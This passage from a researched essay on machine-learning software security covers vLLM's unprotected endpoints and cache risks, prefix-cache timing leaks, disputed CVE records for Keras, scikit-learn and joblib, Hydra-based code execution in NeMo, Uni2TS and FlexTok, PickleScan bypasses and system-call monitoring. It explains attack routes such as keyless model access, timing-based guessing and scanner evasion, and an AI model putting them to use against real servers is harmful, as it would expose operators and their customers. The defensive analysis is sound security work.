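The web server's own port has to stay open, and operators can set an API key that callers must present. An endpoint is a path on the server, such as `/v1/models`, that performs one function. vLLM checks the key only on endpoints that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`.

| Purpose | Example endpoints | API key required? |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard requests to the model** | `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/embeddings`, `/v1/score` | Yes |
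| **Other ways to use the model** | `/invocations`, `/classify`, `/score` | No |
| **Control of the server** | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | No |
| **Status and text tools** | `/health`, `/version`, `/tokenize` | No |
| **Development tools, off by default** | `/sleep`, `/collective_rpc` | No |

The endpoints in the second row undo much of the protection in the first. `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, leads to the same functions as the protected endpoints, so a stranger without a key can use the model at the operator's expense. The control endpoints, which exist on any server that generates text, also let the stranger pause the server, cancel other people's requests or tamper with the model's weights.

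vLLM has a second interface, gRPC, for programs on the same private network. It is off by default and has no authentication at all. When an operator turns it on, it listens on the same address as the web server, so an operator who has made the web server public needs a firewall rule to keep gRPC private.

These gaps make a stolen key less useful to an attacker. The timing flaw that let an attacker work out a key piece by piece got a high severity score, but on a server that exposes every endpoint, the same attacker could call `/invocations` without a key. The key matters most when operators have already blocked the unprotected paths.

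vLLM's maintainers tell operators not to rely on the key alone and to put a *reverse proxy* in front of the server. This is a separate program that receives each request first and passes on only those the operator has approved. It should work from a list of permitted endpoints, because new versions and plugins can add others. A plugin can even silently replace one of vLLM's own.

By documenting the gap, the maintainers have made the operator responsible for closing it. A report that `/invocations` works without a key would now probably be rejected, because the maintainers document that behaviour and so don't promise to prevent it. This is reasonable for `/health`, which monitoring programs need to check without a key, but harder to justify for `/invocations`. An option called `--api-key` suggests that callers need a key to use the model, much as Keras's `safe_mode` suggested that loading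 was safe.

Even careful readers may struggle to work out what they must secure themselves, because vLLM's documentation lists `/inference/v1/generate` both among the endpoints the API key protects and, further down, among the ways to get around the key. A better default would be to require the key for every endpoint except a few status checks, and let operators exempt others by name. vLLM already handles plugins that add endpoints this way, loading only those the operator names.

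### Cache directories

vLLM does some slow work when it starts, such as compiling a model's calculations for the graphics chip. It saves the results in a cache directory, normally `~/.cache/vllm`, and reuses them the next time. Some of these files contain compiled code and others use pickle. Whoever can write to the directory can therefore decide what vLLM runs at its next start.

vLLM's maintainers assume that the directory is private, and they load its contents without checking whether anyone has altered them. A checksum stored beside each file would not help much, because an attacker who could replace the file could replace the checksum too. The maintainers advise users to protect the cache as carefully as the vLLM installation itself.

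On an ordinary computer, this is the same situation as Chen's airtight hatchway. Somebody who can change files in the operator's home directory can usually change the operator's programs too, so changing the cache gains them nothing. But when several teams share a cache to shorten startup, for example by attaching the same storage to all their containers, a team that could otherwise only write to the cache can run code inside another team's server. Each team should have its own cache, or share one that only a trusted build system can write to.

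PyTorch's developers apply a similar rule to their own builds. Their test builds share a cache for speed, and they acknowledge in PyTorch's policy that an attacker could corrupt it. They therefore build every official release from scratch, although this takes much longer.

### Customers who share a server

Suppose the plant company adds a chat assistant that runs on vLLM and sells it to several farming businesses. Every request begins with the same instructions, so vLLM keeps the results of processing that text and reuses them when another request starts the same way. This *prefix cache* saves computing time but also leaks information.

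The leak, CVE-2025-46570, comes from how long the first word of an answer takes to appear. If the company's software always writes "Disease reported:" before the customer's entry, one business could send the same opening followed by "potato blight". An unusually quick answer suggests that somebody else has recently asked about potato blight. vLLM's maintainers cite research that distinguished cached from uncached openings only eight tokens long with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

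An attacker can only confirm guesses this way, which supports vLLM's low severity rating. A long, unpredictable message stays private, but a short entry in a known template, such as a diagnosis in a medical service, may have only a few dozen likely values, and an attacker could try them all.

The remedy is `cache_salt`, an optional field in each request. vLLM labels each piece of cached text with a hash, a short code computed from the text, and reuses the piece only when the labels match. When a request has a salt, vLLM mixes it into the first label, so two businesses with different salts never share cached results, even if their text is identical. The salt has to be a long random secret. If the company used customers' names instead, an attacker could send a rival's name as the salt and repeat the attack.

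vLLM leaves the salt out by default, and it could hardly choose one itself, because it sees a stream of requests and does not know which customer sent each one. Separate salts also cost money, since vLLM must process the standard instructions again for every customer. A company that serves only its own staff might reasonably prefer the speed. The operator knows who the customers are and whether they trust each other, so the operator has to decide. The most reliable way is for the reverse proxy to add each customer's salt, because otherwise the customers who forget it remain exposed to one another.

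Pictures and recordings can leak more directly. A caller may attach an identifier to a picture so that vLLM can recognise it later without examining the whole file. If two customers use the same identifier for different pictures, vLLM uses whichever picture arrived first for both. This can happen by accident, but a customer can also deliberately reuse a rival's identifier to get an answer based on the rival's picture.

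vLLM's maintainers make the client responsible for choosing identifiers that nobody can guess. That is a lot to ask of a farming business that has never heard of vLLM. The plant company could have its proxy remove the identifiers, in which case vLLM recognises each picture by its contents and the mix-up cannot happen. A salt alone may not be enough, because the maintainers describe it as separating the prefix cache, while identifiers also control two other caches.

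Running separate copies of vLLM, as its maintainers recommend, would avoid all these shared caches but require more memory and more machines. The copies may still share a graphics chip. TensorFlow's maintainers warn that one program might be able to learn another's data through the chip, and they direct reports of such leaks to the chip's manufacturer.

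## Written warnings, disputed reports and who decides

Ray's developers tell users to keep clusters on a private network, and vLLM's maintainers tell operators that the API key does not protect some endpoints. Such warnings move risk to the people who run the software, because documenting a danger is not a promise to prevent it. But maintainers do not make the final decision about what counts as a vulnerability. Others can decide that users could not reasonably have known about the danger, or that knowing about it would not have helped them.

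### Google and CERT/CC on Keras's Lambda layers

Before version 2.13, Keras ran the Python code in a Lambda layer whenever somebody loaded the model. CERT/CC notified Google of the danger in January 2024 and on 16 April published a notice, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), which identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2024-3660.

Google sent no formal statement, but according to a summary by CERT/CC's staff, it considered the issue "sufficiently covered in documentation" and therefore not a vulnerability. The documentation was TensorFlow's security policy, which equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

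This applies the argument that models are programs to Keras. Lambda layers exist so that a model can include its author's Python code, and Keras ran that code as its designers intended. The policy warned of the risk, so a user who loaded a stranger's model had accepted it. Google could have added that newer versions of Keras already blocked such code by default.

CERT/CC's staff do not deny that the warning existed. They distinguish the explicit security policy, which the maintainers wrote down, from an implicit one made up of what users take for granted. They think users may assume two things:

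- A model loaded with a trusted library runs only code that belongs to that library.
- Once loaded, the model only computes predictions and does not, for example, contact a network.

Both assumptions are wrong for a model with a hostile Lambda layer. The staff doubt that everyone in the fast-growing model-sharing community knows this. They ask developers to make the written policy and the software match these assumptions as far as possible. They issued a CVE number partly to make the problem "actionable", so that users would update to a version with safe mode.

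When a policy is implicit, users can assume anything, and no maintainer can defend every assumption. A reasonable limit is to count only the assumptions that the maintainers encouraged. CERT/CC was right to publish because Keras's maintainers did encourage the assumptions in this case, if unintentionally. The function's name, `load_model`, suggests reading a file, and the warning that Google relied on was in TensorFlow's policy, which someone calling a Keras function had little reason to open.

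Its record had a weakness, though, because the version number in it did not cover every case. The main remedy is to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later, but the staff mention in the same notice that the new check does not apply to older formats such as HDF5. They advise users to load strangers' models only in the newer format. Somebody who upgraded and read no further could still run an attacker's code by opening an HDF5 file. Google's warning about untrusted models covered this case.

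### What practitioners assume

CERT/CC offered no data on what users believe. Digregorio and colleagues collected some in a survey that accompanied their audit of Keras and skops. They recruited people through social media and direct contact, without revealing that the study was about security. Sixty-two people finished the survey, and the researchers analysed only the answers of the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. Of those 53, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

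Each participant saw four short scripts that load a shared model. They rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Keras, `safe_mode=False`** | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| **Keras, `safe_mode=True`** | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| **PyTorch, `weights_only=False`** | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
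| **PyTorch, `weights_only=True`** | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort are statistically significant, and the one for Keras is much larger. Eight people still worried about Keras's safe mode. Four were cybersecurity specialists, so only 4 of the 44 participants who weren't specialists were worried. Yet the audit found several ways to run code with that mode on.

Keras's `safe_mode=False` and PyTorch's `weights_only=False` can both let a model file run any code, yet 83% of participants worried about this for Keras and only 53% for PyTorch. The word "safe" next to "False" apparently alarmed people, while `weights_only=False` looked like a technical detail. A name like `safe_mode` may therefore work well as a warning even though it overstates the protection.

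The researchers call their results indicative because the sample is small. The study cannot separate the effect of a setting's name from the effect of its protection, because no participant saw the same setting under a neutral name. Participants also learned that PyTorch's restricted mode would require them to get the model's definition separately, perhaps from shared code, which may have made them less comfortable.

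The survey gives CERT/CC some support. Nearly half of an experienced group did not mention code execution when looking at a PyTorch script that allowed it. Users of Keras before version 2.13 had even less warning, because `safe_mode` did not exist yet and nothing in their scripts indicated the danger. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads.

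### Who can issue, dispute or withdraw a record

CERT/CC could publish over Google's objection because maintainers have no veto. According to a comment in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the closest they can come to one is to decline to write a record, wait for someone else to write it, and then dispute it.

Nearly 500 organisations can issue CVE numbers. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, work roughly as follows:

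1. The organisation whose field of responsibility fits best gets the first chance to issue a number. This is often the software's maker.
2. If the maker is not one of the issuing organisations, the finder can turn to an issuer of last resort, such as MITRE. MITRE prefers a request from the maker but also accepts one from the finder.
3. If the maker declines and the flaw is already public, a supervising organisation decides. If it finds a vulnerability, it must have another organisation issue a number within 72 hours. If the flaw is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.
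4. Once a record is public, anyone may dispute it. The issuer can then leave it alone, mark it as disputed or reject it, which withdraws it. The issuer must explain a disputed mark or a rejection in public.

The rules favour publication. If a maker calls something a vulnerability, other issuers should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for accepting a maker's denial. Issuers must not base their decision solely on the fact that a product uses machine learning. They should also issue a number when people outside the project need to act or assess a risk, which was CERT/CC's reason in the Keras case. However, general-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability, so an attacker's model that is simply malware should not get its own record.

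These rules did not apply to the Keras dispute. VulDB's *CNA Rules* page shows that a much older version was in force until August 2024. The new rules might not have settled the dispute either. They direct issuers to agree that a vulnerability exists if the maker changes a default setting to address one. Keras's developers had changed their default, but Google and CERT/CC disagreed about whether the change addressed a vulnerability.

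Another rule, which could matter more in the long run, lets issuers treat something as a new vulnerability because attitudes have changed. The rules give the example of network protocols that send everything as plain text. Issuers could come to treat loading a model with unrestricted pickle the same way. A warning that seemed sufficient when researchers mostly exchanged files with colleagues may not be enough now that millions of people download models from strangers.

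Disputes are rare. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Program's board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the CVE number | Total records | Disputed as of January 2026 | Withdrawn after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| **2024** | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| **2025** | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

Except in 2024, most disputed records stayed in the catalogue. Beardsley thinks the process may be too much trouble for most people, so the low number of disputes does not prove that they accept nearly all records. SecurityBrief US reports that many maintainers fix a questionable bug rather than spend time contesting it. The CVE Program revised its dispute policy in July 2025 after complaints that the process was a "black box", according to a newsletter reposted by PatchControl (2025).

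The program's board has also discussed what to do about records that remain disputed forever. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report that some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others saw more value in showing both sides in the record. For documented risks, showing both sides seems better. The parties usually agree on what the code does and disagree only about who should deal with the risk, so a ruling would hide information that users need.

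### Two disputed records with different excuses

scikit-learn's CVE-2020-13092 shows what a permanent dispute looks like. Its subject is `joblib.load`, a function that many people use to open saved scikit-learn models. joblib is a separate library that uses pickle, so a malicious file can run commands. The CVE Program's *CVE-2020-13092* carries a note that third parties dispute the issue because the function is "documented as unsafe" and using it securely is the user's responsibility.

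The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) concerns a class in joblib that reads arrays from a file. The library's maintainers dispute the record, saying the class is only for caching trusted content.

The two objections sound alike but differ on who may have written the file. The defence of scikit-learn relies on a warning to protect users from files that a stranger may have written, so it fails if users never see the warning. joblib's maintainers argue that no stranger is involved, since the program is reading back data it saved itself. If that is true, the user is safe without having read anything. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's written criteria similarly place functions marked as internal outside a product's supported security boundary.

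joblib's argument is therefore the stronger one, provided that only the program and its owner can write to the cache. It fails for a directory that several teams share, as it does for vLLM's compilation cache. It also offers nothing to people who use joblib to exchange models, because their files do come from somebody else, and for them the warning is the only defence left.

### What happens to users whose scanners still raise the alarm

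Disputing a record does not remove it from the tools companies use to check their software. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the scikit-learn record with a score of 9.8 and the label "critical". The objection appears only in the last sentence of the description. CISA scored the joblib record 7.5.

The advice that accompanies the scikit-learn alert depends on who supplies it:

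- Safety's *scikit-learn Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2022) recommends updating to the latest version that is not vulnerable.
- Debian's *CVE-2020-13092* marks every listed release as vulnerable, up to 1.9.0.
- Rapid7, a security company, tells Debian users that no solution exists and users of Echo Linux to upgrade scikit-learn. It added the second entry on 12 November 2026, more than six years after the record appeared.

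The record covers scikit-learn up to version 0.23.0, so a scanner that compares version numbers will stop reporting the problem after an upgrade, even though opening a stranger's file with `joblib.load` is still unsafe. Debian's entry is more accurate, but it leaves users with an alert they cannot clear. In both cases, the risk depends on whether the program ever opens a file that an outsider could have written, which users cannot determine from a version number.

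Pedro Sampaio of Red Hat complained more broadly, on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2025), that disputes "have no nuance", often stay open forever, and leave most users of the records unable to prioritise them. Sampaio suggested a separate kind of identifier for problems that people should know about but that fall short of a vulnerability. That would suit `joblib.load` well. Until something like it exists, Beardsley advises reading up on each disputed record, since there are so few.

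### The same disagreement inside severity scores

Scorers who disagree about whether loading a file counts as a user action also disagree about whether the attack comes over a network. Four records about malicious files show how much their answers vary.

| Record | What the victim loads | Assumed attack | User action assumed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CVE-2020-13092** | A scikit-learn model | Over a network | No | 9.8 |
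| **CVE-2024-34997** | An array saved by joblib | Over a network, with an account and under special conditions | No | 7.5 |
| **CVE-2026-24747** | A PyTorch checkpoint | Over a network | Yes | 8.8 |
| **CVE-2026-4372** | A Transformers configuration | Local | Yes | 7.8 |

The last two scores, for PyTorch in the GitHub Advisory Database and for Transformers in OSV, are based on the same answers to every question except where the attack comes from. The PyTorch attack is classed as coming over a network and the Transformers attack as local, which accounts for the whole one-point difference.

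If anything, the labels seem reversed. The PyTorch flaw takes effect when a user opens a checkpoint that is already on the machine. In the Transformers case, the library downloads the configuration and then fetches the attacker's package from the internet. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, a local attack includes tricking someone into opening a malicious document, which describes the checkpoint better than the configuration.

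A score of 9.8 for scikit-learn is harder still to defend. It implies that an attacker can attack remotely without any action on the victim's side, but a person or program there must pass the file to `joblib.load`. The score would fit a website that automatically opened every uploaded model. The risk is close to zero for a researcher who opens only their own files.

### What makes a warning fair

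These cases suggest that a written warning can fairly make a user responsible if it meets four conditions. It should appear at the point where the user takes the risk. It should describe the specific danger. The default settings should match it, so that a user who does nothing is protected. And users should be able to follow it and still do the work the library is for.

| Warning | At the point of use? | Specific? | Safe default? | Possible to follow? |
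|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TensorFlow's policy, for Keras before 2.13** | No, it was in another project's policy | Partly, since it covered models in general | No | With difficulty, because Keras had no setting to refuse the code |
| **PyTorch's warning about `torch.load`** | Yes, in the function's documentation | Yes | Since version 2.6 | Usually, but some old files need the unsafe setting |
| **Ray's warning about open networks** | No, it is in a security guide | Yes | Only from version 2.59, in stages | Yes, with a private network |
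| **vLLM's warning about its API key** | No, it is in a security guide | Yes | No | Yes, with a reverse proxy |

Safe defaults probably matter most, because they also protect people who never read the warning. The ShadowRay attacks succeeded against users Ray's developers had plainly warned. When the default is safe, a user has to turn the protection off, and the library can show the warning at that moment. PyTorch comes close to this with `weights_only=False`.

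A specific warning is also easier to act on. A developer who learns from an error message that a file contains a Lambda layer with Python code, and that loading the file will run that code, has something to investigate. "Models are programs" is true, but too general to help the developer decide what to do with that file.

The last condition is easy to overlook, and CERT/CC's advice does not fully meet it. Its staff tell users to load models only from trusted sources and to "always verify the behavior of models before deployment". Few developers can do the second, since hostile code may run only on one particular input. The staff's advice to other groups is more practical. They ask hubs to flag files that can run code, and they ask model authors to prefer formats that cannot. If a library must allow embedded code, they advise its developers to restrict that code to a safe subset of the language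 or run it in a sandbox.

A warning that meets all four conditions still covers only the behaviour it describes. A general warning about untrusted files should not excuse every mistake in the code that reads them, just as PyTorch's advice against loading untrusted data did not excuse the flaws in its restricted mode.

### AI-written reports and written scope

Maintainers also have reason to write warnings to save themselves work. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replies to Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer who described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Dahlman expects AI to speed up the reporting of flaws more than their repair. MITRE also says AI is causing much of the strain in 2026 on everyone who handles vulnerability data, and it plans better tools for sorting claims.

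JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) links AI-generated noise to the growing tension over disputed records. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty. They had earlier become an issuing organisation, partly so that they could refuse what their lead developer, on the blog daniel.haxx.se, called "silly CVEs". They make the first decision, but it can be challenged. In 2026 the same developer, posting as bagder, wrote that someone whose reported flaw they had rejected had taken the case to MITRE.

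A written scope helps a small team settle disputed reports quickly. An AI tool can produce a plausible crash report in minutes, and a volunteer may need hours to work out that only the developer could trigger the crash. If the policy already excludes such crashes, the volunteer can point to the relevant line. In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies from several countries similarly advised software makers, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, to publish a disclosure policy and define how to sort reports and assign CVE numbers.

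It is less clear how far AI-written reports have changed the policies of machine-learning libraries. llama.cpp's maintainers narrowed their policy in January 2026, but the reasons they gave concerned features of the server meant for private use. Such reports can need a lot of checking, as with the advisory that an AI agent produced about llama.cpp in May, whose critical rating was exaggerated.

Makers can also use written scope as an excuse. Dahlman complains that many AI tools are "passing the buck on security" and quotes a reply from the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, to a user who had asked for tighter limits. They said that Cursor's agent can read files without confirmation, and that this is intended and described in the security documentation. Google gave a similar answer about Keras. In both cases the documentation shows that the makers knew about the risk, but it doesn't show whether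 users had a fair chance to avoid it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, limits how far manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU can rely on a warning. It does not govern CVE records.

The act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a product's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell users about any such misuse that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks. They must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use, even if they did not intend it, and normally deliver the product with secure default settings. If a product opens models from public hubs, its manufacturer could hardly argue that a hostile model was unforeseeable, whatever the manual advises.

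Suppose the plant company sells its software as an app for farmers' phones. It must take due care that third-party components do not compromise the app, explicitly including open-source components that nobody sells. If the company finds a vulnerability in such a library, it must report it to the maintainers, address it in its own product, and share any fix it writes. So if the library's policy makes users responsible for untrusted models, that responsibility falls on the company, which cannot meet it simply by passing the warning on to farmers.

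The act does not cover volunteers who publish a library without commercial activity. Foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties as *open-source software stewards*. They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined. The PyTorch Foundation probably fits this description. A company that sells its own product built on PyTorch has the full duties of a manufacturer.

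Under the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those on risk assessment, default settings and components, apply from 11 December 2027.

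## What users and dependent libraries must do with the risk they are handed

When maintainers decline to defend an input, whoever calls the library must check it, and the caller is often another library. For example, the plant company's developer may call one library that calls a second to read the model's settings file. If the maintainers of both libraries assume that someone else has checked the file, it goes unchecked.

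### Three libraries and one unsafe function

In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks told three organisations about a gap of this kind in their libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building many sorts of models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which runs models that forecast trends; and FlexTok, by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, which encodes images. Models that use these libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times in total.

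All three libraries relied on Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. They used its `instantiate()` function to build parts of a model from settings stored with the weights. The function reads the name of a Python class or function from the settings and calls it with the arguments given there. But it can call any function, including the built-in one that runs text as Python code, so whoever wrote a model's settings could run a program on the user's machine as soon as the model loaded.

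| Library | Where the attacker's text could be | Repair | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NeMo** | A settings file packed together with the weights | Version 2.3.2 checks every name in the settings | CVE-2025-23304 |
| **Uni2TS** | `config.json`, next to the weights | A list of permitted modules, July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584 |
| **FlexTok** | `config.json`, or the descriptive text inside a safetensors file | A list of permitted classes, June 2025 | None reported |

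By December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks using these flaws, although the NeMo flaw dates from 2020 or earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) covers every NeMo version before 2.3.2. Users of Uni2TS waited longer for a warning, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026) is dated 10 January 2026, more than five months after Salesforce's fix.

The attack came through the settings. The weights were well protected because Uni2TS and FlexTok accept only safetensors files, and PyTorch's restricted mode should have stopped a malicious pickle inside a NeMo file.

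### Who was at fault

The safetensors format stored numbers and a little text, as its developers had promised. Hugging Face's download library also worked as intended. It lets other developers register a function to decode particular settings, and the Uni2TS developers registered one that called Hydra.

Hydra's maintainers deserve some of the blame because, until Palo Alto Networks found the flaws, they had not warned users that `instantiate()` can run arbitrary code. Still, the function is meant to call whatever the configuration names, and this does no harm when developers write the configuration for their own program.

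The developers of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok bear most of the fault, because they knew that the settings came from downloaded files, which Hydra's maintainers could not have known. Their users had no warning that loading a model could run its author's code. On FlexTok's model page, the research group EPFL-VILAB had users import Hydra's function into their own scripts to load a downloaded file. A fix inside FlexTok may not protect those scripts, because they call Hydra directly.

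A library that passes outside data to a function documented as unsafe is therefore responsible for checking that data. If its developers cannot check it, they should refuse it by default and let their own callers decide whether to allow it. If the documentation doesn't mention the risk, as Hydra's didn't, they still need to find out what the function does, but they share the blame with its maintainers.

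Hydra later got its own CVE record. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) covers versions before 1.3.4 and mentions model loaders that pass on untrusted metadata. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026), an attack works only if another program passes the attacker's configuration to Hydra. NeMo's fix shows that the function could be used securely, so under the CVE Program's rules the fault lies with each program that used it insecurely. But Hydra's documentation did not warn developers of the danger, so a record against Hydra is defensible too. It may also reach more people. Palo Alto Networks counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

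### How the maintainers now check names

Hydra's maintainers first wrote a list of forbidden functions. The list is easy to bypass because Python modules import one another, so a dangerous function can have several names. A list of permitted prefixes has the same weakness, since a name can begin with a NeMo module and end at an operating-system function that the module imports. NeMo's developers therefore look up the object a name refers to and then check what it is, including which module defines it.

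Hydra added its list of forbidden names in version 1.3.4, but the maintainers warn in the documentation that it is not a complete security boundary. They are replacing it with a list of permitted names because, according to Hydra's *Instantiate target whitelist*, configurations sometimes come bundled with models and checkpoints. According to Hydra's *Current breaking changes*, version 1.4, still a release candidate, warns developers who supply no list, and version 1.5 will stop with an error. Developers will still be able to turn the checks off explicitly.

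The whitelist must come from trusted Python code. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* explains that if a configuration could set the whitelist, an attacker could write one that authorises the attack. Transformers' developers made a similar mistake when they let a LightGlue model's configuration control whether remote code was trusted.

Hydra's *Scopes and application integration* also divides the work between libraries. A framework's developers list the framework's components, an application's developers list theirs, and Hydra accepts names from either list while the framework builds a model. This division is sensible because each group knows its own code. But an application that turns off Hydra's checks also turns them off inside the framework, unless the framework's developers explicitly reset them. Permitting a function also means trusting it with any arguments the configuration supplies, and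 researchers exploited that trust to attack Keras through its own functions.

NVIDIA's security policy for Model Optimizer, its library for making models more efficient, applies the same rule to contributors. They must let the caller set `trust_remote_code`, with False as the default, and may not hardcode it as True. They may load a file with `weights_only=False` only if they explain in a comment why it is necessary, confirm that the file is trusted (for example, because Model Optimizer created it), and get a designated reviewer's approval. The rule on `trust_remote_code` would have prevented the flaw in vLLM's Nemotron and Kimi files.

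### When the caller is a service

If the plant company lets customers upload models, it becomes the last caller in the chain. It cannot pass the warning on, because the customer who would receive it may be the attacker.

In its documentation for another tool, Data Designer, NVIDIA distinguishes a team that runs its own configuration from a service that runs other people's. Flexible templates may be acceptable for the team, but in the service they could let strangers run code. The program can be identical in both cases, so a developer who wraps an internal script in a web page may turn a safe call to Hydra into a vulnerability without changing the call.

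The company could accept only safetensors weights and a short list of settings, such as the number of layers. Its own code would match the declared architecture against a table of supported classes and refuse everything else, so it would never pass a customer's text to a function that looks up names. Each model would still need its own sandbox, in case the parser or the model code has a bug.

### Choosing and converting formats

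Users who choose a data-only format remove the file's built-in ability to call functions. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) calls formats that hold only weights "safe from RCE" (remote code execution). That is true of the format but too strong as advice to users, because FlexTok could execute text that an attacker had put in a safetensors file. A safe format also doesn't protect users from parser bugs or a malicious chat template.

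Some models leave no choice. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face came only as pickle files. A team that needs such a model can convert it:

1. Copy the file into a virtual machine that has no passwords and no network connection.
2. Load it there, with the restriction on if possible, and save the tensors as safetensors.
3. Copy out only the new file, then delete the machine and the pickle.
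4. Open the new file with the official library and a model definition from a trusted source.

If the pickle contained an attack, the attacker's code may have controlled the machine and written the new file. That file deserves no more trust than any other safetensors file from a stranger, and it may contain false weights. But the attacker can no longer use pickle to run code on the team's server.

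The isolation matters because Transformers' own conversion tools can run code from a malicious checkpoint. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows that the vendor rejected another report of this kind in November 2025.

### Hashes and signatures

In practice, any change to a file changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that the file is unchanged. It does not show that the file is harmless, because an attacker may have written the original.

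Hashes are most useful after a team has tested a model. The team records the hash, and the server rejects any file that doesn't match it. To detect earlier tampering, the team needs a hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature adds evidence of origin, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Palo Alto Networks points out that developers constantly publish variants of popular models, so an attacker could add malicious settings to a copy and advertise it as an improvement. Checking the signature would show that the copy did not come from the original author, but not whether that author is honest or has lost control of the key.

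Publishers can make a model's origin easier to check. Google advises them to train models with a predefined script in an isolated environment instead of on a developer's computer, so others can audit the process. This might be practical for the university group's small plant model, but large models can need more than the cheaper automated services offer.

### Why a scanner can miss what a loader runs

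PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them and compares the imports with a list of dangerous ones. This works only if PickleScan and PyTorch interpret the file the same way. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2 December 2025) describes three flaws that let an attacker exploit PickleScan's checks.

| Flaw | What PickleScan did | What PyTorch did |
|---|---|---|
| **CVE-2025-10155** | Went by the file's extension, and failed to read an ordinary pickle file with a PyTorch extension | Recognised the format from the contents and loaded the file |
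| **CVE-2025-10156** | Stopped with an error if a checksum in the ZIP archive was wrong | Ignored the checksum and loaded the file |
| **CVE-2025-10157** | Rated an import from part of a dangerous module "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" | Imported it and ran the code |

JFrog reported the flaws in June, and PickleScan's developer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025) dates the first public record to 17 September, so users had more than two months to upgrade before JFrog explained the attacks in detail.

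An attacker needs only one difference between how the scanner and the loader read a file, and such differences are hard to avoid. A loader's developers want slightly damaged or misnamed files to work, while a scanner's developers may build on a stricter parser. If the scanner gives up on a file that the loader accepts, and somebody treats the missing result as a pass, a malicious file can get through.

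JFrog advises organisations to reject any model whose scan fails for any reason. That would have stopped the attacks based on the extension and the checksum. Rejecting every "suspicious" file would have stopped the remaining attack too, but it would also block many harmless models. PickleScan already flags about a quarter of harmless models in one test.

JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) traces the third flaw to exact matching of module names, the same weakness as in Hydra's forbidden list. JFrog still prefers a well-maintained list of dangerous imports to a list of permitted ones, which it thinks would slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. flair's developers switched off PyTorch's restricted mode, so the worry is reasonable. But JFrog also sells a scanner that depends on keeping up with new attacks, and a team with only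 a few models can manage a stricter list.

Scanning is worth doing because it takes little effort and catches known attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety, particularly for files in formats other than pickle. As of January 2026, Hugging Face did not flag NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe, though their settings could have carried the attacks on NeMo and FlexTok.

### Watching what a model does

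A team can also run a model and monitor its actions. Digregorio and colleagues present a tool for this, RE-MOAT, in a June 2026 paper. Like Ali and Case's ModelShield, it records *system calls*, a program's requests to the operating system. RE-MOAT is based on the idea that all models in the same framework need much the same few actions, so any other action is suspicious.

They built and used it as follows:

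1. They ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded what each one did.
2. They checked each kind of action by hand to make sure that a hostile model could not abuse it. This produced a short list for each framework and stage, such as loading a Keras model. The longest list has 21 entries.
3. To test a new model, RE-MOAT completes the framework's own setup, starts recording just before the model loads or makes a prediction, and stops just afterwards.
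4. It reports any action that is not on the list, such as starting another program or contacting a server.

RE-MOAT caught all 31 attacks the researchers tried, 23 of them based on eight published CVE records. Four others used a Keras flaw, not yet public, that the researchers had noticed while watching harmless models. The flaw was that safe mode did not stop a layer called TFSMLayer from loading a separate SavedModel.

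They then loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers inspected them and found all 23 malicious. That is about one in 3,400, not far from the one in 2,600 that Ali and Case found with a similar method. The absence of false alarms is impressive, but nobody inspected the other files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The test covered only loading and left out about 12% of the files because they needed additional libraries.

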